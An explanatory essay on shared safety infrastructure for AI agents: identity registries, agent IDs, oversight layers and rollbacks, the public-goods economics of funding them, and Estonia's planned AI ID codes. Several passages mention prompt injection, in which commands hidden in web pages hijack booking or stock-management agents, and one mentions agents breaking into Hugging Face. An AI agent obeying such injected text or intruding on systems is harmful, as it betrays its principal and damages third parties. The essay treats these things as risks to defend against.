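# Shared safety infrastructure for AI agents: what it would include and who would build it

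## What agent infrastructure is and which parts serve safety

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in open-ended settings, such as buying goods or changing code. Agent infrastructure consists of the technical systems and shared rules outside agents that shape those actions and their effects. Examples include a register that links an agent to a responsible person and a procedure for cancelling a payment that an agent made by mistake. The closest familiar comparison is the internet. A customer can send a card number to a shop's website over an encrypted connection because browsers and shops both follow HTTPS, a common set of rules that no single shop could have established on its own.

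### The basic terms

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book three nights in Lisbon for under €600. The agent searches airline sites, compares hotels, fills in forms, pays with a stored card and writes to the hotel about a late arrival. The hotel may have its own agent answering the mail. A chatbot would only have given advice. With conventional booking software, the traveller would have had to enter every date and preference in a separate field, whereas an agent can work from an incomplete instruction and fill the gaps.

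The traveller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. On a business trip, the principal might instead be the employer, and the two could disagree about who pays for a wrong booking.

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. Thousands of people may use the same travel-booking agent on the same afternoon, each through a separate instance. If instructions hidden in a web page hijack one instance, a hotel that blocks them all turns away customers whose instances are working properly. To block only the hijacked instance, the hotel needs a way to tell it apart from the others.

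A protocol, such as HTTPS, is an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages between computer systems. Some newer protocols are built for agents. Google's A2A, for example, carries messages between agents using HTTP, the web's existing protocol.

Cloudflare's *Investor Day* presentation (2026) reported that daily requests from AI agents on its network rose by 1,700%, or eighteenfold, between 1 June 2025 and 31 May 2026. The company has a broad view of traffic because about a fifth of the web sits behind its network, but it also sells tools for managing bots. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) quote the figure alongside another Cloudflare finding, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. The two figures don't show how much traffic comes from agents, because the first measures only growth and the second includes crawlers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk for search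 engines or for training AI models.

Even the label "AI agent" is used loosely. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta bots made about half of them. Browsers that agents operate, like the one the Lisbon traveller would use, made only 58.2 million requests in September. But in a sample of traffic from Muse, Meta's personal agent, 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments, shopping carts and forms.

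### Changing the agent and changing its surroundings

Developers usually make an agent safer by changing the agent itself. They train the model to follow instructions, filter its training data, or write better standing instructions for it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call these measures system-level interventions. They contrast them with agent infrastructure, which they define as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their surroundings.

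Chan and colleagues compare agent safety to road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the road for everyone who uses it, wherever they learned to drive. They treat the two approaches to agents as complementary. For the Lisbon booking, training might teach the agent to ignore commands hidden in a hotel's web page, and infrastructure might give agents a separate interface to the hotel's booking system, with less room to hide such commands.

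The boundary between an agent and its infrastructure is less clear than the analogy makes it look. Chan and colleagues count the model as part of the agent, along with anything that gives it basic functions, such as memory. An approval screen on which the traveller confirms each payment could therefore be part of the agent or part of the infrastructure, depending on whether the developer builds it into the agent or the bank imposes it from outside.

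Authors also disagree about how broadly to define "infrastructure". Chan and colleagues exclude laws and regulatory action, which infrastructure can help apply. Hadfield and colleagues include "laws, protocols, and institutions", even though Gillian Hadfield is an author of both works. The narrower definition is more useful for asking who builds what, because the people who write a law requiring agents to carry identifiers are not the people who build the register that issues them, and either the law or the register can fail on its own.

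Chan and colleagues list nine kinds of agent infrastructure, which they group under three functions, and describe the list as incomplete. Attribution links actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. Interaction shapes how agents deal with others. Response detects and remedies harmful actions.

| Function | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Checks a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions, so that a hotel can find someone answerable for a fraudulent booking |
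| Attribution | Certification | Lets people make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify one agent instance and link to information about it, including its certificates |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic apart from other traffic, for instance through a separate entrance to an airline's booking system |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag doubtful actions and let a person or another system step in, for instance before a payment goes through |
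| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Gives agents common rules and technical means for exchanging messages, as between the traveller's agent and the hotel's |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce promises between agents, for instance by holding a deposit until the hotel confirms the room |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of events that caused or could have caused harm and gets them to someone able to respond |
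| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's action, such as a double booking |

The nine differ in how many parties must adopt them before they work. An agent ID is useless if no hotel recognises it, and two agents cannot communicate unless both use the same protocol. But an oversight layer or a rollback tool helps even the first company to install it.

They also address different risks. Chan and colleagues think communication protocols and commitment devices matter most for failures of cooperation between agents. Oversight layers and rollbacks matter most when someone misuses an agent or the agent pursues something its user did not intend. Identity binding and agent IDs help in both situations. Chan and colleagues decline to say which of the nine should come first.

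### What good training leaves open

Even if the company behind the traveller's agent has trained it very well, that helps the hotel little, because its booking page receives agents from many developers. Users have modified some of these agents, and others run on private machines where no company can monitor them. The hotel's staff cannot inspect any of them. A developer may publish claims about its agent, but outsiders have few ways to check them, and Chan and colleagues point out that experiments on AI systems can mislead in subtle ways.

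The well-trained agent may also misbehave. Developers have found it difficult to make models robust against deliberate attempts to mislead them, so the agent could still obey a command hidden on a third site. If it then passes text containing malicious instructions to the hotel's agent, the damage happens on the hotel's side, where the first agent's developer cannot observe it.

How an AI agent was trained does not determine who is responsible for harm it causes. An agent is not a legal person, so a claim has to be made against a person or company behind it. If a fraudster sends an agent to reserve forty rooms with stolen cards, the hotel needs to know who sent it. Existing logins help in some cases, since an agent that uses a traveller's airline account acts under the traveller's name. But a login at one airline cannot connect the same agent's behaviour at five others, and some services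 know their users only by a pseudonym. Hadfield and colleagues argue that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 turned out to be OpenAI's, but Hadfield and colleagues expect harder cases in which malicious operators hide their involvement.

For small transactions with results that are easy to check, the hotel doesn't seem to need to know anything about the agent. It can take payment in advance and judge the booking on its merits, much as a buyer of AI-written code can run software to check whether the code works. This approach is less reliable when the harm shows up late or falls on someone outside the deal, such as the owner of the stolen card.

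Infrastructure also leaves a gap here. A register could give the hotel a name, but a court would still have to decide whether the traveller, the developer or the company running the agent should pay. Chan and colleagues concede that identity binding does not settle how to allocate liability. It does make allocating liability possible in cases where nobody could otherwise be identified.

### Which parts count as safety infrastructure

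Chan and colleagues' catalogue covers tools for making agents useful as well as safe, including some that a business might run purely for itself. Safety infrastructure is a narrower category, made up of systems that many separate parties use or rely on and that reduce harm to people other than their owners.

An approval screen in one travel company's app may protect that company's customers very well, but it isn't shared infrastructure, because no other company's agents pass through it. A payment protocol used by thousands of businesses is shared, but it isn't safety infrastructure if it only makes checkout faster.

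Identity binding, agent IDs, certification and incident reporting qualify fairly easily as shared safety infrastructure once several organisations share them. Agent channels qualify when they help contain a wider problem. For example, if malicious text is spreading from agent to agent, airlines and hotels could close their agent channels and keep those for human customers open. Whether oversight layers and rollbacks qualify depends on who can use them. A bank's procedure for reversing payments qualifies because it protects cardholders and merchants across many sites, but an undo button inside one company's internal software does not.

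Communication protocols and commitment devices are harder to classify as safety infrastructure because they serve safety only in some uses. Agents could use a common messaging system to warn one another of a security flaw, but scammers could use the same system to find targets. Commitments can also harm people outside the agreement, for example if hotels' agents committed to keeping room prices high.

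The criterion also covers shared tools for testing agents, which the catalogue leaves out. One example would be a mock travel site with hidden commands planted in its pages, where any developer could run an agent and compare the result with other developers' results. A test suite that a company keeps to itself does not qualify, however good it is. Strictly speaking, the mock site falls outside Chan and colleagues' definition because it does not stand between an agent and the real world, but certification depends on tools like it. Chan and colleagues hold that a certificate should claim only what someone can feasibly know about an agent, and without common tests a hotel has no way to compare one developer's claim with another's.

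Agent infrastructure does not include computing power, memory or ordinary hosting. Chan and colleagues exclude the systems that agents need to operate at all, but note that agent infrastructure will often build on or modify those systems. A cloud company's servers therefore do not count, but a procedure the company uses to stop a harmful agent at a victim's request would.

### Four kinds of goods

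Who will pay for these systems depends partly on who can benefit without paying. Economists commonly sort goods into four kinds by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude those who do not pay.

| | Supplier can keep non-payers out | Supplier cannot readily keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| One party's use leaves less for others | Private good: an hour's work by a reviewer whom a travel company hires to check its agents' bookings | Common good: staff time at an incident-reporting desk open to everyone, which a flood of spurious reports can use up |
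| One party's use leaves no less for others | Club good: a database of known fraudulent agents that only paying members can search | Public good: a published identity protocol that any developer may use free of charge |

(Economists more often call a common good a common-pool resource, which avoids confusion with "the common good" in politics.)

Which cell a piece of infrastructure belongs in depends more on how it is provided than on its technology. A register of agents is a club good if hotels pay a subscription to look up an ID, and close to a public good if anyone can search it for free. One company can supply both kinds. Cloudflare promotes Web Bot Auth, a cryptographic method for verifying an agent's identity, as an open standard, and also sells a bot-management service that website owners can use to filter automated traffic.

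A club good can help or harm people who don't pay for access and have no say in how its members run it. If a members' database makes fraud involving travel agents unprofitable, hotels that never joined also gain, but they lose if the fraudsters target them instead. The subscription price reflects neither effect.

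## Why companies may build too little of it

In the 1950s the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a group should want. Its members should keep building until the sum of everyone's benefit from one more unit equals the cost of that unit:

MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q)

Here Q is the amount built, MBᵢ is the benefit to party i of one more unit (its marginal benefit), and MC is what that unit costs. Every party's benefit counts because one party's use leaves no less for the others. But a company that pays voluntarily has little reason to count others' benefits, so it stops where MBᵢ(Q) = MC(Q). Since each extra unit usually helps less than the one before, the company stops at a smaller Q than it would if it counted everyone's benefits.

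Suppose ten companies all read warnings about agent failures written by analysts who each cost $100,000 a year. The first analyst is worth $250,000 a year to each company, the second $125,000, the third about $83,000, and the nth $250,000 divided by n. A company paying on its own would hire two, because the third would be worth less to it than the salary. Once those two are at work, none of the other nine companies would gain by hiring another. But the 25th analyst is still worth $10,000 to each company, or $100,000 across all ten, so the group should hire 25.

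The shortfall grows with the number of companies. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian models parties with identical costs and benefits whose efforts add up. As more parties join, the total effort that would be best for the group rises, but the total they contribute voluntarily stays the same. Twenty companies should hire 50 analysts between them, but would still hire only two in total.

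### Paying for a shared database

For systems that are useful only when complete, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a simpler test, which is that a system is worth building if the total amount everyone would pay for it exceeds its cost. A shared incident database that costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of ten companies passes, because its total value is $30 million. But each company may still gain too little from contributing to justify paying.

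| | The other nine pay | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays | Gains $2 million (a $3 million benefit less a $1 million share) | Loses $7 million |
| The company stays out | Gains $3 million | Gains nothing |

An equal split would leave every company $2 million better off than having no database. But in both columns the company does better by staying out, so if all ten reason this way, nobody builds the database.

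A contract that takes effect only when enough companies have signed can help. If four companies split the cost, each would pay $2.5 million for something worth $3 million and gain $0.5 million. With only three, each would pay $3.3 million and lose money. So if four have signed and the rest refuse, none of the four wants to leave. Getting four to sign is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that a subgroup that could gain by providing the good for everyone still faces its own collective action problem. Here each company would rather gain $3 million as one of the six outsiders than $0.5 million as one of the four payers, so they could haggle for years.

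The outcome changes if one company values the database at $12 million. That company can build it alone and still come out $2 million ahead, while the other nine use it for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states might act as such members, supplying some AI safety for their own reasons regardless of what others contribute.

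A large company that pays for everything will probably design it around its own needs. It might record the failures that cost it money and leave out those that mostly hurt hotels. And if two companies each value the database at $12 million, each may wait for the other to pay for it. Varian found that when a system's reliability depends on the total effort of several parties and they decide in turn, the first can sometimes do nothing and leave the work to the next. The system is then no more reliable, and sometimes less, than if they had decided at the same time.

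Experiments suggest that people free-ride less than this reasoning predicts. In a typical experiment, each participant receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A purely self-interested participant would put in nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions usually total between 40% and 60% of what would be best for the group, fall when the game is repeated, and rise when participants can talk face to face. The percentages may not carry over to companies, because the participants are mostly students and companies answer to shareholders. Still, a few companies that meet often could plausibly fund part of a database.

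### Waiting for others to adopt

A useful system can also fail when nobody is trying to free-ride. Suppose an agent ID scheme costs a business $3,000 a year and is worth $10,000 a year multiplied by the share of its counterparties that check IDs. Suppose also that every business that adopts the scheme checks IDs. Members then break even when 30% of businesses have adopted it. If only 20% have, membership is worth $2,000, less than it costs, so members leave. Each departure makes the scheme less valuable to those who remain, and adoption falls to zero. If 40% have adopted it, membership is worth $4,000, and businesses keep joining until all of them are members, each gaining $7,000 a year after costs.

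A business that leaves the full scheme saves 3 and loses 10, so it has no reason to leave. But a company that stops paying for the database saves its $1 million and loses nothing, as long as the others keep paying.

This difference determines what kind of help each system needs. If ten companies promise to fund the database, each still does better by breaking its promise, so someone has to provide the money or make the companies pay. For the ID scheme, a believable promise may be enough, because joining is in a business's own interest once it expects more than 30% of the others to join. A standards body that brings businesses together, or a rule that covers enough of them, can create that expectation. A subsidy could also start the ID scheme and end once adoption had passed the threshold, but the database would need funding for as long as it ran.

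For identity schemes, the threshold may be higher than the simple example suggests. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, studied methods of proving who sent a message. Until all honest senders adopt such a method, a recipient can't tell whether an unsigned message is forged or comes from an honest sender who hasn't adopted it. Accepting unsigned messages loses the method's main benefit, but rejecting them cuts the recipient off from everyone who hasn't adopted it.

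A hotel that meets an agent without an ID has the same choice. Suppose a share s of counterparties has adopted the scheme, and the hotel loses 5(1 − s) by turning away agents without IDs. The scheme is then worthwhile only when 10s is greater than 3 + 5(1 − s), which raises the adoption threshold from 30% to about 53%.

Ozment and Schechter describe several ways to get past such a threshold. A government can require everyone to adopt the new method, or only enough users to reach the threshold. Designers can bundle the method with something that helps early users straight away. A single large organisation can adopt it internally, as companies did when they bought fax machines to connect their own offices. A big travel platform might start an ID scheme this way, by checking IDs at all the hotels it lists.

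### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The database example assumes that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they often combine in other ways. Varian illustrates this with a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, it is a summation good. If attackers will come over the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the least diligent builder, and the wall is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its defense is a best-shot good.

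Scott Barrett, who wrote about cooperation between countries, added coordination goods, which depend on everyone doing the same thing, such as using a common standard for measuring time. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces Barrett's table, which lists these goods as needing no shared financing and little enforcement, though participation has to pass a threshold. The ID scheme fits that description closely.

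Most parts of agent infrastructure fit more than one type. For example, writing the software for an ID scheme is a best-shot problem, while getting businesses to use it is a coordination problem. The table lists the type that seems to matter most for each part.

| Part | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Summation | Each report adds to what everyone can learn |
| Identity binding | Weakest link | Fraudsters register wherever the checks are laxest |
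| Certification | Weakest link | One careless certifier makes all certificates harder to believe |
| Cutting off agents | Weakest link | A blocked agent can carry on through any service that still accepts it |
| Rollbacks | Weakest link | If the bank returns the money but the airline won't cancel the seat, the mistake is only half undone |
| Shared tests | Best shot | One good mock travel site can serve every developer |
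| Oversight layers | Best shot | Companies can copy the best design, though each has to run its own |
| Agent IDs | Coordination | An ID is worth more as more businesses check it |
| Agent channels | Coordination | Agents and websites need to agree on how the separate entrance works |
| Inter-agent communication | Coordination | Both agents must use the same protocol |
| Commitment devices | Coordination | Both sides of a deal must accept the same way of holding a deposit |

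Free-riding should be worst for the best-shot parts, where only the best contribution counts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted that people would free-ride most on goods of this kind and least on those where only the worst contribution counts, and its experiments strongly confirmed this. A developer who expects someone else to build a good test site has a strong reason to wait. But a best-shot good needs only one willing funder, so underinvestment in it may be the easiest kind to fix.

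In weakest-link parts, a company that cuts corners also lowers its own protection, which discourages free-riding, but the party that cares least still sets the level of protection for everyone. Varian shows that when parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if it depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest effort. If hotels accept IDs from thirty registries instead of three, the worst of the thirty is likely to be worse than the worst of the three. Hotels can avoid this problem if they know which registries are careless and refuse their IDs.

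The two types also call for different legal rules. For a summation good, Varian finds that a fine works if it falls on whoever can prevent failure most cheaply and equals the harm to the others. For a weakest-link good, making parties pay for every failure, however careful they were, does not generally produce the right effort. A negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and charges only those who fell below it, can do so. Under this rule, a registry that had checked passports to the required standard would owe nothing if a skilled forger got through.

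### What companies have good reason to build

All of this assumes that a company benefits much less from infrastructure than others do, which may not be true for many parts of it. Alan Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies have strong incentives to build most of this infrastructure because it makes their products more valuable.

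Companies have the most reason to build tools that help users control their agents, because people will prefer agents they can control. These tools include spending limits, previews of what an agent is about to do, undo functions, and monitors that flag a possible misreading of an instruction. The buyer gets the benefit and can pay for it, so others have little opportunity to free-ride. But Chan sees cases where the interests of company and user conflict. A developer might set the default spending limit too high, or hide the undo button for some kinds of action.

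Companies also gain from infrastructure that helps agents deal with websites and with one another. A hotel wants its website to keep out spam but let in paying guests, so firms that sell bot-blocking services have a reason to adapt them to agents. Developers want their agents to negotiate with other companies' agents, so they have a reason to build communication protocols, reputation systems and ways to make binding commitments. These need common standards, which Chan expects existing internet standards bodies to supply. Relying on those bodies is reasonable because agreeing on standards is a coordination problem, and Barrett thinks such problems need little enforcement.

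A company can also pay for a public good by selling something alongside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopping centre that offers free parking and recovers the cost through its shops. Cloudflare seems to do something similar by offering an open method for identifying agents and selling a service for managing them. But the encyclopedia notes that a rival shopping centre could open next door without a car park, let its customers use the first one, and charge lower prices.

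Chan's case for private provision is much weaker for systemic risks, which are failures that spread across many organisations at once. Suppose several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock. An attacker who plants a malicious instruction on one supplier's website could hijack the agents at all of them. Companies could pool anonymised data to spot such failures early, or agree on "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges halt trading. But few customers choose an agent based on how much risk it creates for everyone else. Companies might act to protect the industry's reputation, and Chan notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an information-sharing agreement between leading AI companies. Competition could still lead companies to share less than is needed.

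Even where companies do build, Chan has doubts about three qualities of the result:

- **Security.** Users may not notice weak security or may prefer convenience, so companies can underspend on it. Chan is fairly optimistic here, because large technology companies stake their reputations on security and private companies championed HTTPS.
- **Neutrality.** A company that runs an agent channel could let its favoured agents make more requests, or secretly exempt them from blocking. The temptation is greater if it also sells agents.
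- **Interoperability.** A platform might keep users by making their agents' IDs or reputations useless elsewhere, much as a business cannot move its profile from Google Maps to Yelp.

Chan had seen no evidence of the last two problems and mainly recommends that governments watch for them. But they follow naturally from the privileged-group case. The company most willing to pay by itself for shared infrastructure is likely to have a large agent business, and that company also has the most to gain from biasing the system in its favor.

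Chan reasons from what users will buy and assumes that companies respond to incentives fairly rationally. This reasoning therefore applies less to harm to people who are not customers of anyone involved, such as the owner of a stolen card. It can help predict which systems companies will want, but they may not get those systems. In the ID example, every business wants the scheme at full adoption, and the scheme can still collapse.

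### Competition and spending on safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. A company that takes the time to develop carefully may lose the advantage of being first. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, so they cannot reward the careful company, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. The paper adds that being first may not be worth much in AI, which would weaken the pressure to rush.

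*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more mixed result with a mathematical model in which one "upstream" provider supplies a language model to several competing "downstream" firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This would damage the agencies' reputations, but the provider would bear none of that damage directly.

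Events happen in a fixed order. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, each firm negotiates its fee with the provider separately, the firms decide how much safety training to add, and then they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost of accidents that training can reduce. The amounts of safety data are k for the firm and n for the provider. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's own work, and β how quickly accidents fall as data grows.

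Tsoy finds that each firm has a target level of safety and adds to what the provider supplies until it reaches that target. Competition raises the target above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. This does not mean the firms spend too much on safety, because industry profit leaves out harm to customers, as does the "market welfare" measure in Tsoy's main analysis. Very strong competition can also reduce investment in safety, since firms with thin profits have less reason to invest.

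The provider, by contrast, may spend too little. Its safety work helps every firm it serves, but it pays for that work before negotiating fees and then captures only part of the gain. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately, so the provider doesn't receive that payment. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider captures half of each firm's gain, and ρ is one half. Tsoy's formulas then imply that, as long as the firms still add training of their own, the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

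In that range, the final products are no less safe, because the firms make up the difference. But the firms lose money, since each one separately does work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Safety suffers when the best amount of upstream work would have made the products safer than the firms' own target.

Tsoy's provider can refuse access to any firm that does not pay, so its safety work is closer to a club good than a public good, but it still underinvests in safety. Excluding non-payers therefore does not guarantee that the owner of infrastructure that companies hope to fund through subscriptions, such as a members' database of fraudulent agents, will receive enough of the benefit to build it well.

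In the model, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment, but very strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Shifting existing liability between the provider and the firms changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on. Both results depend on simplifying assumptions, including that firms are similar, enforcement is perfect and the language model does not let one firm drive out the rest. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and studies only smaller errors that become rarer with more data. The model is therefore of little use for understanding the systemic failures Chan describes, where the case for private provision was already weakest.

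### Is safety as a whole a public good?

KEI's *Social Goods* quotes a passage in which Samuelson called the pure public good a "strong polar case" and expected many real government activities to be a blend of public and private. People often generalize less carefully, moving from examples like the incident database to the claim that AI safety itself is a public good.

Blomquist and colleagues find that AI safety involves a mix of public and private goods. A low risk of disaster from AI is fully a public good, because nobody can be kept from enjoying it. Knowledge about safety comes close, since it tends to spread even when companies try to protect it. But the computing power, research money and skilled people needed to produce that knowledge are scarce, and those who control them can withhold them. For example, any number of organisations can use a published procedure for responding to incidents,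 but the experts who know how to carry it out can work for only a few at a time.

They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI systems safer often makes them more capable, or requires capable systems in the first place. Better methods for understanding how a model works, for example, can help people oversee it but can also help them build a more powerful one. A company or government that sees safety research as a source of advantage may refuse to share it, even if sharing would make everyone safer. The overlap also gives companies a commercial reason to pay for some safety work, because a more reliable agent is a better product.

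Shared infrastructure is mostly safety work that is easier to separate from capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues think this separation is possible for monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident-response procedures, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. Research on aligning models with human intentions, improvements in reliability, and methods for overseeing very capable systems are harder to separate. Evaluation belongs to both groups because some tests need sophisticated AI. Even the mock travel site could be hard to separate, because a developer could use it to train a more capable booking agent as well as to check for unsafe behaviour.

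Calling all of safety a public good could also discourage those best placed to provide it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the label may spread responsibility so widely that leading developers and states feel less of it, and that companies may invest less if they expect to have to give the results away. A spending limit in a company's own agent doesn't need the label, because customers want it and will pay for it. The case for outside money is much stronger for an incident database that helps ten companies but that none of them would build alone.

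## Registers that tie an agent to a responsible person

A hotel that loses money to an agent needs someone to hold responsible. The agent's identifier helps only if somebody has already checked who is behind the agent, for example against a passport or a company register. This check is the core of identity binding. A registry issues agents' identifiers and keeps the associated records.

The simplest registry would be a public directory of agents and their owners. Any hotel could use it to trace a bad booking in seconds, but anyone who came across an agent could also find out who owned it. Two plans from the summer of 2026 avoid a public directory. One hides the principal behind a pseudonym, and the other extends the national identity number that Estonians already use.

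### The workshop design

On 8 and 9 August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry met to discuss infrastructure for agents. Hadfield and colleagues describe the identity system they designed.

The traveller from the Lisbon example first registers the booking agent with a third-party registry, which records the traveller as its principal. The registry then issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). The registry can use this identifier to find the principal, but a hotel can't tell from it who the principal is. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a licence plate. A passer-by learns little from the plate, but someone with good reason can ask the registry who the owner is.

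Comparing pairwise identifiers to licence plates is slightly misleading, because a licence plate looks the same to everyone. In existing web login standards, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user. The airline might know the traveller's agent as 7F3Q and the hotel might know it as K29D, so the two could not match their records by comparing identifiers. Hadfield and colleagues don't say whether they intend each service to see the same identifier or a different one. If the identifiers differ, hotels can't warn one another about a fraudulent agent by circulating its identifier. They would have to report it to the registry and rely on the registry to act.

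A hotel or other counterparty then decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the PPID exists, or ask for particular items from an "agent profile" that the registry holds. A museum selling a €12 ticket might check nothing, while a bank might want proof of authority before it moves €50,000. Similarly, people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents could have to provide extra information before renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

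The profile would vary by industry, but Hadfield and colleagues expect some parts to become standard.

| Part of the profile | What it holds | In the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bill of materials | The AI models that the agent uses, the evaluations of the model or agent, and the agent's provider | The travel company, the language model it uses, and the agent's score on a test with hidden commands |
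| Principal | The legal person for whom the agent ultimately acts | The traveller, or the employer on a business trip |
| Authorisation | What the agent may do and who approved it | Book three nights for under €600, approved by the traveller |
| Additional fields | Details for a particular setting, such as the agent's aim or the systems it can work with | "Find a hotel in Lisbon", and the booking formats that the agent can read |

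A neutral third party could hold sensitive material in escrow and release it only under agreed conditions. The material could include the profile, the principal's details and the links between principals and PPIDs. If the agent's actions had caused harm, the escrow holder would disclose some or all of it under due process of law.

Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start building these registers without new legislation or a new government body, because existing and proposed standards already cover many of the parts they need.

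### From a complaint to a name

The fraudster whose agent reserves forty rooms with stolen cards might resell the rooms cheaply to real guests. When the order arrives, the hotel asks for a PPID, the registry confirms that it is valid, and the hotel saves it with the booking. Three weeks later, after the guests have gone home, the cardholders dispute the charges and the bank takes the money back.

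The hotel sends the registry the PPID, the time of the order and its records of the loss. The registry can confirm that it issued the identifier and can stop vouching for the agent, but it doesn't hand over a name. To get one, the hotel or the police must ask a court to order disclosure. If the judge accepts that the agent caused the harm, the escrow holder releases the principal's name and the authorisation for that agent, so the hotel can sue the principal. The rest of the profile stays sealed.

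What the principal authorised may matter almost as much as the principal's name. An order for forty hotel rooms suggests a malfunction or a hijacking if the principal had approved one room for three nights, but that excuse is much weaker if the principal had approved unlimited purchases.

The procedure is also expensive relative to small losses. Forty rooms at €120 come to €4,800, and a court order against a registry in another country could easily cost more. The registry could make disclosure easier, but then a stalker or a business rival could more easily get a name by posing as a wronged hotel. The workshop proposal doesn't specify what standard of proof a complainant must meet.

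*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the law earlier. It describes a "legal attribution gap" in which current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper proposes an independent legal registry that ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable legal instruments would accompany the registration, and software would evaluate them at the moment the agent acts. A one-room limit in such a system could stop the forty-room order before anyone lost money. The system would also require far more of everyone involved than the workshop design does, since someone has to write the limits in a form that software can apply.

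### Estonia's personal code and its machine twin

Estonia already has much of this infrastructure for people. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains how it works and how it might extend to agents. Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, but he presents the essay as personal reflections, not government policy.

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. State registers, banks, pharmacies and school portals file their records under it, so their systems can match records about the same person when they exchange data. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. A thief cannot log in or sign a document with the code alone, because both require an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, together with a PIN.

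The codes also make it easy to record delegation. When an accountant files a company's taxes, the accountant logs in under their own identity and the tax office looks up what the company has allowed. Ilves calls each permission a mandate, which records who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. The tax and customs portal alone offers at least 191 permissions. The system does not provide for agents. If a shop owner lets an agent do the accounts by logging in as the owner, the tax office sees only the owner, and the agent can do everything the owner can.

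In June 2026 Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to fix this with what the government called "AI ID codes". A person or company could, for example, let an agent only view data, only prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a set financial limit, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026).

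Ilves describes the design then under discussion. A person would request a linked machine identity, a second code in the same format as the personal code but from a visibly different series. The working assumption was that these codes would begin with 9. A separate register would link each code to its owner, who would attach mandates to the code. For instance, the shop owner could give the 9-code permission to prepare a tax return until 31 December but not to submit it. When an agent logged in with that code, the tax portal would be able to identify it as software, identify its owner, and enforce the limits of its mandate.

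### Why an ID code is not legal personhood

Ilves says Estonia is not now aiming to give agents new rights or legal personhood, in reply to a Bloomberg headline that the country would grant AI bots "legal rights".

Ilves calls the 9-code a digital twin of its owner, who can entrust it to one agent or many and keep it when switching to different software. If an agent with a mandate orders the wrong goods, the code identifies the owner. The code would not make the agent a legal person, such as a company, that can make contracts, own property and be sued.

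Other governments are considering something closer to personhood. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress has a bill for companies that humans would create and own but only agents would operate, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. One possible benefit they see is that businesses may be more willing to deal with an agent they can sue, but they warn that people could escape liability by shifting it onto the agent. A register could list a company run by agents as the responsible party, so a hotel might trace a fraudulent order to a company that has no money.

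### What has happened to the Estonian plan

The draft law that followed in October was narrower than the June announcement and drew criticism from practitioners, state agencies and lawyers. The government allowed 12 days for consultation, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business publication in Estonia.

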